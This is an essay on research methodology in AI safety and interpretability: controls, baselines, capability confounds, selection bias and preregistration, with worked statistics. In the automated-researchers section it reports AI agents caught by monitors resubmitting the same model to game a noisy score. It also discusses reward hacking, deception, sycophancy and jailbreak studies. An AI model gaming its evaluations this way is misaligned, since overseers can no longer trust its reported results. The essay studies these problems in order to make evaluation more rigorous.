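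A badly built control can also create a misleading finding. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* re-examined earlier tests in which researchers pushed a model's activity in some direction and measured how much its output changed. Pushing the activity towards an SAE's reconstruction had seemed to have an abnormally large effect compared with pushing it in a random direction. However, the random directions in some of the earlier tests were flawed because they partly subtracted the original activity. When the random directions instead followed the statistics of real activity, the effect of pushing towards the SAE's reconstruction no longer looked abnormal.

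Researchers can also randomise the network under study. Christopher Potts (2026), in *Methodological disaster zone*, the notes to a song about disputes in interpretability, warns that a powerful enough search will find a direction that correlates with almost any target in a large network, even one with random weights. Potts, a Stanford researcher who also worked on AxBench, reports that structure found in random networks does not carry over to new cases, so a demanding test on such cases can expose it. The test is limited because researchers may have already used every relevant example to find the structure, and because very flexible methods can, according to a proof Potts cites, find arbitrary structure in any network.

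### The untouched network as a control

An even simpler control for a learned dictionary is the network's own neurons. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number from the incoming activity, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the activity that later layers read. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

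In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The audits counted a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what counts as "one thing".

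Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a related result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's activity as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron that seemed to mix concepts, because it was active on questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel, added "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

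The essay had a mixed reception. Newsroom America's report on it (2026) cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. But neurons can serve as a control even if the sceptics are right, because a learned dictionary should easily beat them if they really are too mixed to interpret.

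On some measures, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do no better than the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse as SAE features, so a paper can't count sparsity alone as a benefit of the SAE. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

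That figure may not be typical. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons for each piece of text. For someone tracing a computation by hand, the number of neurons matters, not the share.

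For safety work, it matters more whether neurons can do the jobs that researchers train dictionaries for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their descriptions and the texts that activate them most, with no training or labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers should therefore credit a new dictionary's training for its steering results only if the dictionary beats well-chosen neurons. Labels clearly help with detection, but this does not show that a dictionary trained without labels would help too.

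Claims that single neurons are interpretable need a null control, because people and language models can find a pattern in almost anything. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a 2013 study of image models in which single neurons seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. High scores for neuron descriptions are more convincing when a paper also reports the scores for random combinations on the same test.

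### Harmless training data as a control

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training. In the first demonstration, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The supposed ingredient is the harmfulness of the training data. The 2025 forum post *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes an attempt to leave it out.

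The author asked Claude for 250 correct and harmless answers with a scatological theme, got 203, and kept the first 200. For instance, the answer to a question about what one might find on a pavement is "dog poo". A separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in them. The author fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on these answers and then asked it the eight questions from the original study, 200 times each. Another model rated the replies for harm. Most were harmless, but a few were harmful, including a wish to hack government systems and advice to mix household cleaning products.

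At first the author compared this model only with the original GPT-4.1-nano. Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, pointed out in the comments that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce 1–2% misaligned answers on these questions. Evans suggested training another copy on the same questions with ordinary answers. The author did so, and that copy gave fewer harmful replies, so ordinary fine-tuning does not explain the whole effect.

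The two datasets also differed in how much they changed the model. Loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the training answers, fell from about 6 to about 1 on the scatological answers and from about 3 to about 1 on the ordinary ones. The drop was roughly two and a half times as large for the scatological answers, so the larger change could have caused the misbehaviour. Another reader rewrote the scatological answers in mystical language, so that "the farmer spreading manure is consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". Loss on these answers started even higher, at about 7, but training on them produced less misbehaviour than training on the originals. A high starting loss alone is therefore unlikely to explain the misbehaviour, although this is one run on a dataset that still mentions manure.

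Training on just any dataset probably doesn't cause emergent misalignment. The original study found no misalignment after training on secure code, or on insecure code written for teaching. The forum experiment suggests that odd but harmless data can produce a weak version of the effect. One commenter noted that the average harm score hardly rose, so the result is little help in working out how much of the stronger effect comes from harmful data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a reason why many datasets might produce the effect. When a model learns from narrowly harmful examples, general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution than misbehaviour confined to the topic.

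Fine-tuning on harmless data can also reveal faults in the scoring. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, seemed to become misaligned after fine-tuning on several ordinary datasets. Reading the answers by hand showed that the scoring had counted other faults as misalignment. A model trained on fiction sometimes drifted into a story instead of answering, and one trained on finance gave mediocre medical advice. When the scoring instructions discounted such answers, only traces of misalignment remained, in those two models and on certain kinds of questions.

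A commenter on the scatology experiment compared it to a result from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. When researchers gave the rewards at random, Qwen models still improved. The commenter said this discredited "quite a few poorly controlled preprints" that had credited gains to their own reward schemes, but did not name them. Another reader replied with a critique arguing that papers of this kind, possibly including the random-reward one, had measured the original models' scores incorrectly. If the starting score is too low, any training seems to help, even with random rewards, so a random-reward control still needs an accurate baseline.

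### Capability as a control

Many safety scores rise when a model simply becomes more capable. Someone who claims that a technique made a model safer therefore has to ask whether a more capable model without the technique would have scored as well. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worked out how strongly common safety benchmarks follow capability:

1. Collect the scores of many models on twelve capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale.
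2. Find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between models (the first principal component). This is each model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models.
3. Rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour in this table.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
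|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

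For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this standard, the first four safety benchmarks are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Scores on the last two get worse as models become more capable.

Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots, and the correlation for TruthfulQA was still 69.7%. Safety training therefore can't account for most of that correlation. Without this test, the correlation could be explained by the companies with the most capable models also doing the most safety training.

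A high correlation across models does not mean that a benchmark is useless for testing a technique on one model. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence fits its results, is a good example. If a model always states confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*, its score on yes-or-no questions is

(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

and lower is better. The first term measures how wrong the confidence is, while the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so scores 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time but claims only 85% scores 0.0575, which is much better, although its confidence is less accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. But if a technique changes one model's stated confidence and leaves its answers alone, the second term stays fixed and the score measures what it should.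 Authors of technique papers can check for this by reporting the model's general capability before and after.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, models judge whether recorded actions are unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. A null control that always answers "unsafe", without reading the records, gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe records. In R-Judge π is 52.7%, so the control scores 0.690 and beats five of the 21 models with usable answers.

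R-Judge's correlation with capability also depends on the measure. The correlation with a general-knowledge test was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records judged correctly. The correlation for safe records was 0.85 with the first nine models, so correlations from a handful of models are unreliable.

Some safety scores measure more than capability. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a separate test of resistance to attacks on a model's safeguards. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is not evidence that they measure safety in general.

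Two other studies also suggest that safety is not a single quality. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation in 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks, and that three factors were needed to describe the results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same capability ranked models similarly, while those meant to measure the same safety property often did not. Researchers therefore have to adjust for capability separately for each benchmark.

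One could reply to Ren and colleagues that a benefit that comes with capability is still a benefit. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine is better off with a correct answer, whatever made the model more accurate. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but they argue that developers will make models more capable anyway, so safety research should add something that this would not. A technique that improves truthfulness by improving general knowledge can still be worth using, but a fair test would compare it with other ways of gaining the same knowledge with the same resources.

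The reply also applies only to risks that shrink as models improve. In Wang, Han and colleagues' sample, models with more knowledge tended to do better at customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44).

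## Choosing test settings after seeing results

Researchers can tune the baseline well, give it the same information and run sensible controls, and still report a misleading win if they choose the test setting after seeing the results. The invented lie detector shows three ways in which this setting-selection bias arises:

- Selective reporting: the researchers test the detector in ten settings and publish the three in which it beat the prompted model.
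- Adjusting the setting: the detector loses, so the researchers shorten the conversations, switch to another judging model or drop a confusing group of questions, and stop once it wins.
- Searching over techniques: the setting stays the same, but the researchers try 150 different detectors in it and publish the best one.

Researchers can do all of this in good faith. Those who drop a group of questions usually believe that the questions are badly written, and they may be right. But people look harder for faults in a test when their technique has lost. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a bug in the code that read off models' answers, which created a false gap of 48 percentage points on one test. Researchers would have had less reason to look for the bug if the gap had favored their own technique.

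### How much luck can add

Suppose a technique has no true advantage over the baseline, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant win for it anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false win in *k* settings is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. The technique's expected lead in its best setting also grows with *k*. Measured in standard errors, that lead is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution, which was 2.25 for the 50 tuning attempts.

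| Settings tried | Chance of a false win, independent tests | Chance of a false win, correlation 0.5 | Expected best lead, independent tests | Expected best lead, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 64% | 34% | 1.87 | 1.32 |

Many papers use a two-sided test, which splits the 5% evenly between false wins and false losses. Each setting then has a 2.5% chance of a false win, so the chance of at least one is 22% across 10 independent settings and 40% across 20.

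Settings are rarely independent, because they often share a model, a training run or a set of questions. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, each measured lead can be written as

√ρ · *c* + √(1 − ρ) · *e*

where *c* is luck that all the settings share and *e* is luck specific to one of them. Choosing between settings can only exploit *e*, so the expected best lead shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Correlation also makes agreement between settings less convincing. If the technique had one lucky training run, it may win in seven settings out of ten, and a reader will take that for seven confirmations.

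Researchers who keep adjusting a setting until their technique wins don't fix the number of attempts, *k*, in advance. If their techniques are useless and each independent attempt has a 5% chance of producing a win, about half of them would have a win by the fourteenth attempt.

The standard correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten settings, the technique must lead by 2.58 standard errors in a one-sided test instead of 1.64. The correction also works for correlated tests, though it is stricter than necessary. But it requires a complete count of the tests, and few people record every variation they tried and dropped.

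Choosing the setting with the best result also selects for real differences between settings. Suppose a technique's true lead varies across settings with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 points. The measured leads then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and the best of ten settings shows a lead of 7.7 points on average. Only 36% of that lead (3²/5²) is real, so a second team that repeats the test in the same setting will find a lead of 2.8 points on average. If the team picks a new setting at random instead, the average lead will be zero. The 2.8 points may still be worth having if users need the technique in that setting, but they don't show how well it works in general.

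### Noise in safety evaluations

The size of a standard error, in percentage points, depends on the size and quality of the test. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of whether a model's safeguards withstand attack. The usual datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use as few as 40 or 50. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the standard error is 4.1 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%.

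If researchers compare two defences on 150 requests each and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 5.8 points. In the best of 10 such comparisons, a defence that adds nothing would lead by about 9 points, and in the best of 20, by about 11. Testing both defences on the same requests removes some of this noise, because an unusually easy or hard request affects both.

Technical details of the setup add noise beyond sampling error. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model several times, changing details such as how the conversation was formatted and how precisely the computer stored the model's weights. They considered every version a reasonable attempt at the same experiment. Among the versions that kept the model's standard instructions, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

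The reported success rate also depends on which model judges the outputs. Across more than five million outputs, two widely used judging models gave success rates that differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found in a human audit that judging models were on average no better than chance on the unusual outputs that such tests produce, so some reported gains may come from judging errors.

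Researchers can defend almost any of these choices, so changing them after a poor result is easy to do and hard for readers to notice. Beyer and colleagues also give reasons for using small tests. Small tests cost less to run and let more people do the research, and 50 requests are enough when the effect is large. A technique that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 10% does not need favorable settings to show an improvement. Choosing settings after seeing results is most misleading when the claimed improvement is only a few percentage points, as it is in many technique papers.

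### Automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) shows what happens when the search over techniques is very large. AI agents looked for training methods against ten alignment failures, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The 1,601 methods mentioned earlier come from this study.

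For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any score. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

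(score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if performance on any one benchmark does not improve. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions.

The number of methods ranged from 44 for reward hacking to 221 for sycophancy. The best method closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking and 26% for sycophancy, so the largest gain came from the search that tried the fewest methods. Luck alone cannot explain an improvement that large, but it can inflate the result. Chen and colleagues point out that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards.

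In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the monitors caught, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these re-runs reached the top three for its failure, but none became a method that the study reports. Researchers do the same thing when they train a model with several random seeds and publish the best run, though they usually don't think of it as cheating.

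#### Tests that the agents did not optimise

To find out how much of the gain was real, Chen and colleagues withheld two further tests from the agents. One was a held-out benchmark for each failure, on which the top-scoring method beat the untrained model in all ten cases. For each failure, they then picked whichever of the leading methods did best on this benchmark. After that, the benchmark was no longer a clean test, because it had been used to choose the method.

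The other test was Petri, an audit in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for up to five turns. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. Nobody had used Petri scores to select anything. The chosen methods scored better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

The methods also worked on larger models, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. Some of this evidence is slightly weaker because it comes from the held-out benchmark that had been used to help choose the methods. The Petri results on the larger models do not have that problem.

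These checks make it very unlikely that the methods merely exploited noise in the benchmarks. They are less informative about other settings, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out tests that provoke each failure in the same way as the original benchmarks. For deception, for example, the original and held-out tests both cover models that lie under pressure but not models that lie because someone instructed them to.

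The team also chose its models after seeing some results, namely their scores before training. It used only models that scored between 5% and 90% on every benchmark, and among those it preferred the one with the most room to improve. This is sensible for testing whether agents can repair a badly behaved model, but a developer whose model already behaves fairly well should expect smaller gains. A low starting score can also be partly bad luck, in which case some of the later improvement would have appeared without any method.

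#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented every idea and trained it with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

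The comparison favored the agents. They saw a score after every attempt and could build on what had worked, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw a result. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 methods, while the human figure was the best of one to seven ideas per failure. One chart in the company's version compares the average of the agents' best methods with the average human idea, so it selects the best results only for the agents. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

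By a rough calculation, the best-scoring of 150 equally good methods would look about nine points better than it is. The benchmarks average about 200 test examples, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the untrained model scores 50%, the standard error in the share of the gap closed is 7 points, or about 3.5 points after averaging over four benchmarks. The expected maximum of 150 draws is 2.65 standard errors above the mean, or about nine points. The true figure is probably lower, because every method answers the same questions and their errors are partly shared.

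For jailbreaks, which are attacks that get around a model's safeguards, the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. Selection can explain only a small part of that difference. For sycophancy, the agents' best method closed 26% and the best human idea closed 12%, and selection could explain more than half of the difference.

Chen and colleagues also ran a fairer experiment. They started 30 new searches from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups kept the best of many attempts, so the upward bias largely cancels out when they are compared. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests agents that can iterate gain little from a human starting point. The experiment did not test how well the humans would have done if they could also iterate.

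#### Two versions of the claim

The study has a company version and a preprint, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The two versions report the same main results but describe them differently.

| | Company version | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures | Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures |
| Effect on general capability | "preserving" | "largely preserving" |
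| What the humans developed | "methods" | "one-shot methods" |
| What decides whether a fix works | "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" | "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" |

The version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's blog falls in between. It keeps the title, but its summary already says "largely preserving".

The preprint's term "well-characterized" fits the evidence better than "reliably," which could lead readers to expect success on new failures too. The team chose these ten failures because researchers had already studied them widely and had public benchmarks for them.

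The study rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on a capability test fell entirely below the untrained model's interval. With tests of 200 to 300 questions, a method could lose roughly 11 points and still pass. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop is within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance, even though some are measured from the same model's starting score. General knowledge scores held up for eight of the ten methods, and mathematics scores for seven.

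Chen and colleagues list other limits. The benchmarks and audits are only stand-ins for misbehaviour in real use. The team did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, or whether the methods damage abilities other than the three it measured. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas than the 28 participants did.

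### What preregistration prevents

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan of the hypotheses, settings and analysis before collecting any data. Medical journals expect it for clinical trials, and Gringras, who trained as a doctor, brought it to a study of scaffolds. A scaffold is software that organises a model's work, for example by splitting up a task or asking for a second opinion. The study ran six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers:

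| Scaffold | How it works | Change in share of safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model reasons step by step and can use simple tools | −0.8 points |
| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the answer | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, answers the parts separately and combines them | −7.3 points |

Three of the five predictions failed, according to Gringras's earlier forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The critic did not make models refuse more harmless requests, scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark did not stay the same under every scaffold, and safety did not decline steadily as scaffolds became more complex. In the post, Gringras credits the registered plan with preventing these results from being quietly rearranged. A revised paper from October 2026 counts the predictions differently and confirms one of four, that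 a critic makes models less sycophantic.

Choosing which results to report could have changed the conclusion about map-reduce. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy 16.8 points less often than without it, while Llama 4 resisted it 18.8 points more often. Each figure is based on about 500 questions per condition, so these are real differences between models. A researcher who tested only Claude Opus 4.6 could have warned against map-reduce, while one who tested only Llama 4 could have recommended it.

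Researchers have similar freedom in how they analyze results. Gringras listed in advance 29 choices that a researcher could reasonably make in more than one way, then re-ran the analysis under many combinations of them. The harm from map-reduce was significant in all 18 main versions and in 91% of the relevant versions in a broader set. For the critic, the main analysis showed a small but significant drop in safety, while about three quarters of the broader set showed a significant improvement. A researcher could therefore have chosen a defensible analysis to support either result for the critic.

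### What preregistration leaves open

A registered plan can commit researchers to a bad test. Gringras registered a set of questions as a measure of sycophancy, then noticed that they were about the models' own design, such as whether a model uses a certain kind of network component. Gringras replaced the questions through an addendum and kept the originals as a control. The change was justified and is public, but it altered the test setting after registration.

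A registered test can also be significant when the pattern it was meant to detect is absent. Gringras planned a test for a steady decline in safety as scaffolds became more complex. The result was overwhelmingly significant, and under the plan Gringras could have claimed success. But the share of safe answers was 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce, so almost all of the decline came from map-reduce. Part of that drop was due to the test format, because map-reduce usually lost the multiple-choice options when it split up a question. On two of the benchmarks, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for a fifth.

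A plan also doesn't catch mistakes in carrying it out. The forum post reported that models scored 16.2 points higher on a bias benchmark when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list, but the October paper gives a gap of 4.8 points. The revision also excluded 2,000 answers because a provider had supplied a different model from the one in the plan. Readers can follow these corrections because the data and the deviations from the plan are public.

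A more serious gap is that researchers can choose a favourable setting before they register anything. Suppose the lie detector's developers privately try it on ten kinds of conversation, find that it does best on price negotiations, then register a single test on new negotiations and follow the plan exactly. The new data remove the part of the detector's lead that came from luck, but in the earlier numerical example it would still lead by 2.8 points. Readers would not learn that its average lead across all ten settings was zero. To prevent this, the developers would have to register before the first exploratory run, which is rarely practical, or disclose what they had already tried.

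Researchers who register a study can still report unexpected findings if they label them as exploratory. After seeing the main results, Gringras designed a separate experiment to compare answer formats. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of five models, at 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6. When the models answered in their own words, Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.2, at 75.0% against 60.0%. The two formats were also scored differently, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the judge. Gringras calls the experiment exploratory, and confirming its results would require a newly registered study.

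### How held-out settings wear out

Testing in a held-out setting protects against lucky results, even without a plan, because a result that came from noise will not carry over. It can also show that a technique works only on the benchmark researchers used to develop it. When Chen and colleagues let their agents optimise a single benchmark instead of several, the resulting method did not generalise.

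A held-out setting offers less protection each time researchers reuse it. If they check it, change the technique and check again, they have begun to choose the technique by its held-out score. After 20 rounds, picking the best held-out score inflates the result just as picking the best of 20 ordinary scores does. Beyer and colleagues therefore suggest that the makers of safety datasets release new held-out sets regularly, for example every quarter.

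In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent optimised its results on the Petri audit directly, whereas the main study had used Petri to check whether a method worked beyond the tests used to find it. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Because that attempt was chosen by its score on the same audit, a fresh audit would probably give a lower figure.

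## Settings that separate a technique from cheaper alternatives

A technique's win in a test may tell readers almost nothing if the technique would probably have won even without adding anything to what cheaper methods can do. This is true even if the team registered the test in advance, ran it once on fresh data and reported the result honestly. Readers learn more from a discriminating setting, where the result is much more likely if the technique adds something beyond those methods than if it does not.

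### How far a win should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks a new technique has a 30% chance of adding something, and the researchers can test it in one of two settings. In the weak setting, the technique would beat the baseline 90% of the time if it adds something and 80% of the time if it doesn't. A useless technique can succeed that often when, for example, the baseline has a poor prompt. In the discriminating setting, the technique would beat the baseline 60% of the time if it adds something and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

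Let *p* be the reader's belief before the test, *a* the chance of a win if the technique adds something, and *b* the chance of a win if it does not. After a win, the belief should be

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

| | Weak setting | Discriminating setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a win if the technique adds something (*a*) | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of a win if it does not (*b*) | 80% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio (*a*/*b*) | 1.125 | 6 |
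| Belief after a win | 33% | 72% |
| Belief after a loss | 18% | 16% |
| Overall chance of a win | 83% | 25% |

A win multiplies a reader's odds by the likelihood ratio. Odds of 30 to 70 become about 34 to 70 in the weak setting and 180 to 70 in the discriminating one. About 15 independent wins in the weak setting would shift the odds as much as one win in the discriminating setting.

Researchers who want a publishable win have a reason to prefer the weak setting, where they will get one 83% of the time. Trying many settings also weakens the evidence. If a team runs ten independent discriminating tests and reports a single win, the win should raise a reader's confidence in the technique to only about 40%.

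Nobody knows *a* and *b* exactly. A null control helps to estimate *b*, since it shows how well a version without the essential ingredient does. Four properties of a setting also help to make *a* high and *b* low:

- Room to fail: the cheap rival does not already solve the task. If it does, even a good technique cannot win.
- A stated cause: before the test, the researchers can explain why the rival should fail and the technique should not. Without such a reason, the rival may have lost because of a bad prompt or bad luck.
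- Relevance: the same cause will be present where people intend to use the technique.
- An independent check: the researchers can tell whether the technique succeeded without relying on the technique itself or on a score that it can satisfy in some other way.

In the invented lie-detection example, short factual answers left almost no room for a probe to beat the tuned prompt, which caught 81% of lies when even an oracle caught only 82%. The researchers could instead ask about a company's internal records, which the monitored model has been given and the judging model has not. The judge cannot recognise a false answer by reading it, but a probe might detect that the answer contradicts information the monitored model has. A company would face the same difficulty whenever it monitored a model that had more information than the judge. The researchers can check every answer against the records.

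### Sparse autoencoders where ordinary probes struggle

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, deliberately looked for settings in which SAEs ought to win. An SAE has already sorted the model's activity into features, so a probe that reads those features should need fewer examples and be harder to mislead. This head start hardly matters when clean data are plentiful, so they chose four conditions that make probing difficult:

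- few training examples, from 1,024 down to 2
- unbalanced data, with between 5% and 95% positive examples
- wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped at random
- test texts that differ from the training texts, for example because they are in another language

The study used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. Most experiments used Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probe was a linear classifier trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The study compared it with five standard methods, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks, each with ten configurations.

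Kantamneni and colleagues' main test, which they call a "quiver of arrows", measures what a practitioner gains from having SAE probes available. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method with the best validation score, and the result is that method's test score. The researchers ran this test with five standard methods, then again with SAE probes added. Adding an option can lower the test score, because the new option sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

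SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity or imbalance. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked them for 14 of the 113 datasets and got slightly worse results. Validation data can't guide the choice of probe when labels are wrong or test texts differ from the training texts, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those conditions. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on unfamiliar texts.

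One dataset shows why the expected advantage did not appear. The task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature scored 0.99 on English sentences, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.64 after they were translated into French. It responded to the English words but not to their French translation. The feature was easy to describe, but it did not represent a general concept, as SAE features were assumed to.

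#### Wins that a better baseline removed

Several results at first favoured SAEs. One feature was active on ungrammatical sentences that a standard dataset had labelled grammatical, which revealed errors in the labels. Another showed that the AI-written texts in a dataset tended to end in a full stop, while the human ones tended to end in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then used logistic regression to find both problems too.

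They also investigated why an earlier report by Bricken and colleagues had found a small advantage for SAE probes. That report combined each feature's activity across the whole text, whereas the main experiments here used only the last token. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won depended on how both sides read the text:

| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
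| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token or a learned weighting of the whole text | 8.7% |

A paper that left out the results below the middle row could have reported a ninefold increase in wins. Most of the gain came from reading more of the text, which the baseline could also do. The comparison covered at most 60 datasets, so the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of at most six datasets.

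These results are strong evidence against using SAEs for ordinary probing, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of features might give a probe only a small advantage. For example, if probes using perfect features would beat the baseline 20% of the time and probes using useless features 10% of the time, a loss would lower a 30% belief that the features are perfect only to 28%.

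Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the company's interpretability team had also expected SAE probes to handle unfamiliar data better, but that this mostly proved false. In a partial exception, SAEs did better at detecting personal information, though they did worse when all the data were in English. The team now considers SAEs most useful for discovering things that nobody has thought to look for. Ordinary probes are poorly suited to this because they need labelled examples of something already known. But a language model that reads the outputs doesn't need labels either, and Kempf and colleagues found that it did about as well as the SAE method at finding differences between models.

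### A sharper reason for linear probes to fail

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) proposes a more specific condition in which linear probes should fail. A model seems to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts have to overlap, which is known as superposition. A linear probe can still detect a concept in combinations it was trained on, but may fail on new ones.

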